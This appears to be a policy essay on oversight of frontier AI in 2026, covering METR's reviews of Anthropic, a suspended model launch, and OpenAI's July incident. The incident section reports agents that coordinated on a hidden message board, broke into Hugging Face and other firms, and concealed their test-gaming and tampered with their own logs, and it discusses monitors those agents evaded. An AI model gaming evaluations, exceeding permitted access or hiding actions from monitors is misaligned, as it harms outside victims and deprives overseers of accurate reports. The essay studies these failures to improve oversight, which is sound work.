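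The case for "low" is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks it into eight claims. For example, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company lists several limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment.

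METR's review of this part came out on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and didn't investigate Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

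METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Their limited capability is a poor reason to go faster, because that reassurance disappears as the models improve. METR had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Material left out of the public report also persuaded METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so the public report was more reassuring than the private version.

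The second assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and put in about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They took no money from the company but accepted free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

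METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its public evidence is mainly an index that combines many tests into one score. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

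Outsiders can't settle this because much of the relevant evidence is secret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of its most worrying conclusions, but the public can't read the analysis behind it.

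Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because if the company has found a much cheaper way to train models, publishing it would speed up the race that oversight is supposed to restrain. But a public body could read such material without publishing it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but he backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

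Anthropic's decision to drop a planned check midway through the assessment is harder to defend. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion about it. A government that wanted to reserve 25% of computing power for safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would need auditors to make this same check without the company being able to cancel it.

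### Did the checking change anything?

METR found a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

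The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed this early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it.

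On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR may have hastened the announcement, but the dates alone can't establish that.

There are other signs that checking helps. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. Bot Mutiny also describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected systems in use, though METR had not verified the patches. The exercise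 bears most directly on control, since a misaligned agent could have used the same vulnerabilities.

Outsiders without access can do much less. Anthropic had reported a staff survey on how much its Mythos model increased productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, such as what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It also asks Anthropic to explain its view, even if the company has to redact some of the evidence. The November assessment did roughly that, which was an improvement.

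In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has since started giving a METR team access like an employee's, so that evaluators can understand as much as the company does. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they check. Amodei has compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would require many of these METR staff to withdraw. Above all, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

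Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's two later reviews, which weaken the charge about independence because METR publicly contradicted an important part of the company's account. (One member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.) The charges about staff and authority still seem right. Two and a half people are very few for one of the largest AI companies, and METR notes that it could lose access in the future if it criticizes redactions. It can warn people about a dangerous model but can't stop the company from using it. In the formula, METR raises $e$ and leaves $a$ to Anthropic.

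AI companies also help design the laws that might restrain them. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his complaint that the bill also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block an AI system. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, but in reply he listed steps that had lost Anthropic money or political favor, such as supporting California's AI safety law and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. Both men may be right about the company's record, but if restraint depends on law, it is risky to let AI companies write the rules for when a government may stop them.

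### A release stopped in three days

The US government has shown that it can stop a release quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's statement that at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 it received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers and kept its other models available.

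Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's analysis, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, likewise describes an order about foreigners' access that ended in a shutdown for everyone.

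The letter gave no specific security reason. According to techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), the order followed conversations between Amazon and the White House about researchers who had got Fable 5 to provide information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic suspected the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Blockchain News reports that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness involving tasks such as debugging software.

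On these accounts, the reason was the government's fear that the model would help people attack computers, not misalignment. A perfectly obedient model would pose that danger too, perhaps to a greater degree. A misaligned model might refuse to help the attacker and still pursue aims of its own.

The episode is therefore better evidence about restraint in general than about protection from misalignment. It shows that officials can use existing powers to take a leading model away from its customers within three days of launch. If an evaluator had found that Fable 5 was sabotaging its users' work, they could perhaps have acted as fast.

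They might also have used the wrong tool. An order about nationality doesn't address a model's goals. American employees could presumably have continued to use the models inside Anthropic, where a misaligned system could tamper with its successor. The order also came after customers had already had the models for three days. According to Blockchain News, President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that let federal agencies vet frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The launch came a week later, so the agencies could have had at most seven of those days.

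An unexplained order also gives developers little guidance. If the government objected to hidden aims but didn't say so, the company may fix the wrong thing instead of looking for hidden aims in its next model. Restraint can reduce the risk of misalignment only if the people who give the orders learn what the evaluators have found, and there is no sign that they did in this case.

### Buffers between steps

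Samuel Hammond wants artificial gaps, or buffers, between steps in AI capability. These would give evaluators and officials more time to make contact with each other. Software companies, evaluators and alignment researchers could all use the same time, so adaptation and alignment needn't compete for it.

That is the most attractive thing about the idea, and it works as long as the jobs take about the same time. Since people can do them side by side, a buffer that is long enough for all of them has to last as long as the slowest:

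$$B = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

Suppose the software repairs take one month, the new tests three, and a proper study of the model's aims six, all starting at once. A six-month buffer covers all three. If the buffer must also give workers time to change careers, and that takes five years, the evaluators will be ready four and a half years before it ends. They would surely find some use for the extra time, but anyone who defends it as necessary for alignment has to say what alignment researchers would do with it.

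METR's work gives a rough idea of how long a buffer for oversight would have to be. Its review of automated research covered the models Anthropic had on July 15 and came out 113 days later, on November 5. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would both have ended before then. The six months that Westover suggests, or the AI Futures Project's nine, would have left time to act on the findings. At twice the old rate of progress, models improve as much in 113 days as they once did in seven and a half months.

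Better access for evaluators could shorten this. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration only a week after its team finished working at the company. If evaluators can start before a model's training ends, a buffer of two or three months might be enough for a first verdict. A government could therefore shorten the delay by building better oversight. It would find the labor market much harder to speed up, because even a generous program can't cut a three-year degree to three months.

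### Which institutions have to keep up

People who reject the adaptation benchmark can accept almost all of this reply. They can agree that somebody has to check AI systems and be able to stop them, but point out that this is a reason to wait only for auditors and decision-makers, not for labor markets, schools or general legislation.

Even if the US had already retrained every displaced worker, METR would still have had two and a half people at Anthropic and a heavily redacted report. Another country might have high unemployment and confused courts, but also a well-staffed inspectorate that could read everything and halt a training run. Anyone who thinks misalignment is the main risk should prefer the second country, at least unless its troubles start to weaken the inspectorate.

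The critics go slightly too far if they dismiss legislation altogether. Officials could suspend Fable 5 in an evening because Congress had passed export control laws years earlier. Evaluators will need a law to get access that a company can't withdraw. But a legislature could grant these few specific powers and leave copyright, employment law and the taxation of AI companies for later.

General adaptation may also help oversight indirectly. A government whose staff use AI every day will probably find it easier to hire and understand good inspectors. This supports adopting AI soon in the relevant agencies, but it doesn't justify making developers wait until hospitals and law firms have caught up.

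The reply still holds, but it supports a much narrower rule than the adaptation benchmark it was supposed to defend. AI should advance no faster than independent people can examine the newest systems and get a dangerous one stopped. This rule would be easier to apply than one about society as a whole. A government can count the days between a model's first internal use and an outside verdict on it. It can also find out whether anyone besides the company has the power to stop that model, and test that power in a drill.

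The evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading companies were already going too fast under the narrow rule, whatever was happening to jobs, because oversight was behind. METR needed months to judge the July models and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. The government moved faster, but for a different reason and without explaining it.

Overseers could do their job well and still find that nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe. Their review would not make the model any less dangerous, so a rule that let developers go ahead once competent people had reviewed the model would fail in the same way as the broad adaptation benchmark. The rule has to make developers wait until there is good evidence that the model is safe, which makes it a safety benchmark measured by independent people.

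## Crisis response after the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Evidence that a model is dangerous protects people only if somebody acts on it in time. The July intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other companies to score better on a hacking evaluation, tested whether AI companies and governments would act in time.

METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then the agents knew how to produce the test's answers. They mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that their cheating would look like honest work, and they tampered with records of their own actions for the same reason. The incident was therefore evidence of concealment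 as well as recklessness, although the agents were hiding from a scoring program and wrote openly about their plans elsewhere.

### From the first message to the restart

Most of the dates for OpenAI come from the company's own accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An OpenAI agent leaves the first message for other agents |
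| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices activity of this kind in late May |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes its tests |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI gets an alert, traces the attack to its own models and announces this |
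| July 23–30 | Anthropic searches its records and reports three break-ins by its own models |
| August 4 | State attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
| August 6 | Meta confirms a similar incident |
| August 10 | Senator Sanders demands that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause |
| August 18 | OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some of its training |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back for longer |
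| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra; Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Mid-September | The Senate blocks an attempt to advance an AI shutdown bill |
| November 19 | The main federal bills on AI shutdowns and incident reporting are still proposals |

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. The models had internet access that Anthropic thought they lacked, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But one older model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, while the newest of the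 three models stopped.

*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Irregular had also given a Meta model internet access by mistake. More cases came out later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much wider search, and Mission Local cites Reuters' discovery that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

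### Detection was the slowest part

A crisis response consists of detecting the problem, deciding what to do and containing the damage. At OpenAI, detection took by far the longest. Agents first reached the internet on May 26, and the alert that led the company to the cause came 54 days later. OpenAI then took one day to establish the link between its agents and Hugging Face, and another to tell the public.

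An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access in late May but didn't get the warning to the people who later needed it. When the agents caused an outage in July, the security team opened an incident, closed some of the holes and unknowingly wiped the message board. The leaders of that response didn't understand that agents had been communicating, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. By July 8, the agents were back online and had a new message board.

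OpenAI also had tools that could have caught the agents. Its chain-of-thought monitors already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident. Still, the actual alert came eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, even though they had written down what they were doing.

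Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which may help explain the gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company in a race has a reason to skip monitoring on tests it considers safe, but it then also loses the chance to notice problems in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded its models after they used unintended methods, which can teach them to do so again.

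The victims did not reliably detect the intrusions. Hugging Face noticed the one against it and stopped it, but Claude broke into three organizations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A society with better security would catch more attacks like these, but a company that trains dangerous agents can't count on the victims to tell it what its agents are doing.

OpenAI's slow detection was mostly an organizational failure. A team had seen some of the evidence, and the company knew how to look for more. This supports the view that alignment depends on institutions, because better procedures could have stopped these particular models before they reached Hugging Face.

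No outsider has fully examined why the warning in May had no effect. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted the METR and Redwood investigation to 18 days ending on July 13, and the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had responded. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff did, although it has an independent account of the agents' actions.

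### Decisions inside the companies and outside them

Once OpenAI knew the cause, it quickly stopped the evaluation, locked away the prototype that had led the attack and paused some of its training. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review. Containment was also fairly fast, partly because Hugging Face had already begun it. But the agents were still getting further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19, the day of the alert, so a later alert could have made containment much harder.

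OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof to those who want to continue after a severe alert. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In early July, OpenAI resumed its tests without understanding what had happened. Under the new rule, staff who were equally uncertain would be expected to pause.

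Governments responded mostly by sending letters. State attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law. They also told the company to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on August 24, and California's attorney general announced an investigation. Senator Josh Hawley planned an inquiry and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

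The White House relied on cooperation. In early August it invited the leading companies to discuss a voluntary framework for cybersecurity testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an official saying OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about Astra's delay. OpenAI itself decided to pause after the incident, whereas in June the government took three days to get Anthropic's Fable 5 switched off for fear of misuse.

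Congress moved quickly at first, with two House members introducing the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's announcement. According to Congressman Lieu's office, the bill's main provisions would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems, let the government order such steps based on an incident's severity, and require companies to report incidents. A separate House bill would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits.

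Sanders ended his August letter by threatening that he and his colleagues would act if the companies didn't. He then proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. In mid-September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) found three AI safety bills in Congress and no timetable for a vote on any of them. That week, Republican John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, advocates said they hoped the next Congress would pass the kill switch and incident reporting bills, according to Giella's *What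 Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

Legislation was the slowest part of the response, but a faster Congress might have passed the wrong fix. OpenAI could already shut its models down in July. It didn't do so earlier because the people who could shut them down didn't know they needed to. Audits and incident reports address that failure more directly than a kill switch does, although a legal duty to keep a kill switch could matter a great deal with a system that resisted being turned off.

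### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Of the main US frontier AI laws, only California's SB 53 had an incident reporting rule in force in July 2026, and it didn't apply to the OpenAI incident. The law gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

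New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The effect of the deadlines would have depended on when they began to run. OpenAI might have counted from July 20, when it traced the attack, while a strict regulator might have counted from about May 26, on the theory that the company knew what its team knew.

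| Rule | Time to report a case like this | Counting from July 20 | Counting from May 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | July 23 | May 29 |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | July 25 | May 31 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | August 4 | June 10 |

These dates apply only if each rule would have covered the incident, which is doubtful. New York's final text follows California's closely and may leave a similar gap. The EU code belongs to a law about models that companies place on the European market, so it might not cover a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

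OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, before any reporting deadline counted from July 20 had passed. If the deadlines had been counted from May, even the longest would have required a report a month before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters more than whether companies get three days or fifteen to report it. A rule that covered any unauthorized internet access by a frontier model would have applied in May, when there was still time to prevent the attack.

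Such a rule would produce many reports of minor events that somebody would have to read. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, California's SB 53 already requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

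State senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The bill would have required annual outside audits, and an auditor might have asked why OpenAI's monitors didn't run on its most dangerous tests. But a yearly audit could easily have missed the eight weeks in which the problem grew. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but after the incident it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026).

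### What emergency planners had found missing

Researchers had described several of these gaps a year earlier. RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) found no shared definition of a loss of control incident and no agreed warning signs that would trigger a response. It recommended clear channels for developers to alert governments and containment plans made in advance.

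OpenAI's late-May team needed something similar on a smaller scale. In August the company said it was writing clearer rules about when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. An organization that tests models for dangerous hacking skills should have settled those questions before the testing began.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research, also found that people used the term "loss of control" in incompatible ways. It proposed that companies start by limiting where they deploy AI, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. That is sensible advice, but OpenAI's agents got internet access even though the company had denied it to them, so companies also need to back such limits with monitoring.

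The plans look much worse once an AI has spread around the world. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing specialized software to hunt the AI. All three could do enormous damage or fail. Better emergency planning is therefore most useful while the AI is still running on computers its developer controls.

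### Would developers carry on anyway?

In August 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, published *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He doubted that it would. In his thought experiment, a company whose AI does most of its intellectual work catches a model trying to escape. People who want to stop would say the AI is plotting against its developers. Others would answer that models often do strange things, that this was a single case and that more training could fix it. They would also point to the money at stake and rivals who weren't stopping. Without a way to settle the argument, the company might well patch the problem and continue.

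Shlegeris's argument gave too little weight to temporary stops like the ones OpenAI made. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept one large run on hold until August 28, 39 days after it had traced the attack. It wrote that the changes had caused great cost and delays to its research. According to KQED, it had also paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

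But OpenAI did carry on, and six days after the restart it released Astra, which it had rated as critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic did pause some training later. The companies treated the incident as a reason to fix their procedures and training, much as Shlegeris expected.

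OpenAI had some evidence for its decision. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the original incident, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never attempted one.

That is a big improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. A clean record over 100 tests is therefore still barely compatible with a 3% rate, at which about 36 of 1,200 agents would misbehave. In July, one agent's message was enough to draw in others. The calculation is also valid only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, so it doesn't apply to a model that hides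 its failures during them.

The July incident was an easier case than the one Shlegeris described. The agents were trying to get a better score and, as far as anyone knows, had no plan to escape human control for good. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet for long. A company that privately caught a much more valuable model misbehaving would face less outside pressure to stop, and stopping could lose it more money.

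The warning in May is a different kind of test. OpenAI continued because the warning didn't reach the right people, and nobody there seems to have understood it and decided to continue anyway. Shlegeris's argument assumes the company already knows it has caught its AI, but OpenAI didn't know that for almost two months.

### When there is no time to respond

People disagree about how close the incident came to the disaster that safety researchers fear. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, says in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Kokotajlo treated the incident as a real loss of control in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Jackson is right that OpenAI regained control in July, but the agents had by then spent weeks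 doing things that nobody in charge knew about, so the recovery is a poor basis for confidence about a more capable system.

A response works only if people finish it before the damage becomes irreversible. If $H$ is the time until then, they need

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{contain}} < H$$

In July, $H$ was effectively unlimited because people could later stop or repair everything the agents did. OpenAI could take 54 days to detect the problem and still recover.

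Suppose instead that the damage becomes irreversible once the agents have the access they had by July 12, which was administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They had got back onto the internet on July 8, so $H$ would be about four days, or 96 hours. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and then gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If stopping the agents takes no time, the response takes up to an hour, well within the 96 hours. But agents working a hundred times as fast would reach the same point in about 58 minutes, two minutes before staff would have to stop them.

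Real attacks wouldn't speed up so neatly, because agents have to wait for other people's computers to respond. Detection may also be a bigger problem than speed. The first 30 minutes begin only when a monitor detects something, and a more capable model might keep its plans out of its written reasoning. In that case, $t_{\text{detect}}$ could be weeks again, however fast the staff respond.

OpenAI eventually wants its monitors to shut down the most dangerous activity without waiting for a person. That would remove most of the human delay, and in a fast attack, an automatic shutdown is probably the only kind that could come in time. But the company would then depend on AI systems to recognize misbehavior by other AI systems, so it would need good evidence that the monitors were reliable before it built the faster model.

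## How much extra time lowers misalignment risk

It takes time to get good evidence that a monitor works and to find out whether the model it watches has aims of its own. People worried about misalignment can therefore support the same delay as people who want adaptation to set the pace of AI, even if they disagree about its value. An extra year might halve the risk of misalignment or hardly change it, depending on when it comes and what people do with it.

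### A dangerous operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a dangerous operation. The patient could die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. A better surgeon might be available next year, if the patient lives that long. The disease stands for the ordinary deaths of 170,000 people a day, and the operation stands for launching a superintelligence that might cure aging or kill everyone.

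In the simplest version, people launch superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, that person could expect about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability $x$ then raises life expectancy whenever

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stressed that this doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, because the simple version leaves out too much. It also depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

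The more realistic choice is when to launch. Write $P_0$ for the risk if people launched today, and suppose safety work reduces it at a steady rate $k$, so that after $t$ years it is

$$P(t) = P_0\,e^{-kt}$$

While people wait, about one in 40 of them dies each year. After a successful launch, one in 1,400 does. The average person's expected years of life are then

$$E(t) = 40\left(1-e^{-t/40}\right) + 1400\,e^{-t/40}\left(1-P(t)\right)$$

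The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best moment to launch comes when waiting a little longer stops paying off. At yearly rates, waiting gives a person one more ordinary year, and safety work lowers the risk by $kP$, which is worth $1400kP$ years. Against that, the person has a one in 40 chance of dying before the launch and missing $1400(1-P)$ expected years, which costs $35(1-P)$. The two sides balance when

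$$1 + 1400kP = 35(1-P)$$

Solving for $P$ gives the risk at which people should launch:

$$P^* = \frac{34}{35+1400k}$$

If today's risk is below $P^*$, they should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait $\ln(P_0/P^*)/k$ years. The table starts from a risk of 50%.

| Safety progress ($k$) | Launch threshold ($P^*$) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | 50% | 700 |
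| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years | 44% | 709 |
| 0.05 | 32% | 8.7 years | 32% | 770 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 19% | 899 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.8 years | 5% | 1,190 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9 years | 1% | 1,322 |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch, because fast progress soon completes the safety work, while slow progress adds little safety as people die waiting. If the rate of progress, $k$, is below about 0.024, they shouldn't wait at all. The best wait is longest at an intermediate rate of around $k = 0.08$.

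An early launch date can come with a high risk. Launching immediately at $k = 0.01$ carries about a 50% chance of killing everyone, while launching after two years at $k = 2$ is fairly safe. The date is early in the first case because there is little hope that alignment research will lower the risk, and anyone who could speed that research up should do so before launching anything.

When safety progress is slow, the model's advice is also fragile enough to be close to useless. As Bostrom adds further assumptions one at a time, the best wait stays reasonably steady, between about seven and 11 years, if safety progress is a moderate 10% a year. With progress of 1% a year, the best wait starts at zero, jumps to 29 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, returns to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, and becomes 4.4 years if people value each additional year of life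 a little less than the one before.

### When institutions ignore half the findings

In this simple model, $k$ covers both what researchers discover and what companies do about it. Researchers can discover a problem without companies acting on it, as happened with OpenAI's lost warning in May.

As an illustration (not Bostrom's result), suppose safety research would reduce the risk at a rate of $k = 0.1$ if companies acted on all its findings, but they act on only half, so $k$ falls to 0.05. The best launch date then moves about nine months earlier, the risk at launch rises from 19% to 32%, and the average person loses about 130 expected years. Waiting until the risk fell to 19% would take almost 19 years instead of nine and a half.

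On these numbers, getting companies to act on the other half of the findings would lower misalignment risk more than nine years of delay would. That supports the view that alignment depends on institutions, at least those that handle safety findings.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's model counts only people who are alive now. It treats extinction as bad because billions of lives would be cut short, and it gives no weight to people who might have been born later. Bostrom limited the model this way on purpose and left the effect on humanity's long-term future for another paper. He said in the forum discussion that he doesn't endorse this approach as the whole of ethics, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

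One commenter pointed out the strange result that a 97% chance that everyone dies gets the same score as a plan that certainly kills a random 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, but it leaves some people to carry on, so anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even when the outcomes match. That is a fair reply about the comparison, but it doesn't give future generations any weight.

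The more damaging criticism is that counting life-years leaves out other things that people alive today want. Many want their children to outlive them and don't want the world to end. Bostrom accepts that concern for children favors a later launch, but points out that younger people also have parents, who would benefit from an earlier one. Another commenter defended his approach by saying that people don't behave as if the distant future mattered much to them, since they have fewer children than ever and politicians argue mostly about the living.

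Even weak concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer, though. A third commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait went from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for 1,008 years. In the example above, with $P_0 = 50\%$ and $k = 0.1$, the same sacrifice moves the launch from 9.5 years to about 20 and cuts the risk from 19% to 7%. The model's launch dates are therefore early in large part because it gives future people no weight.

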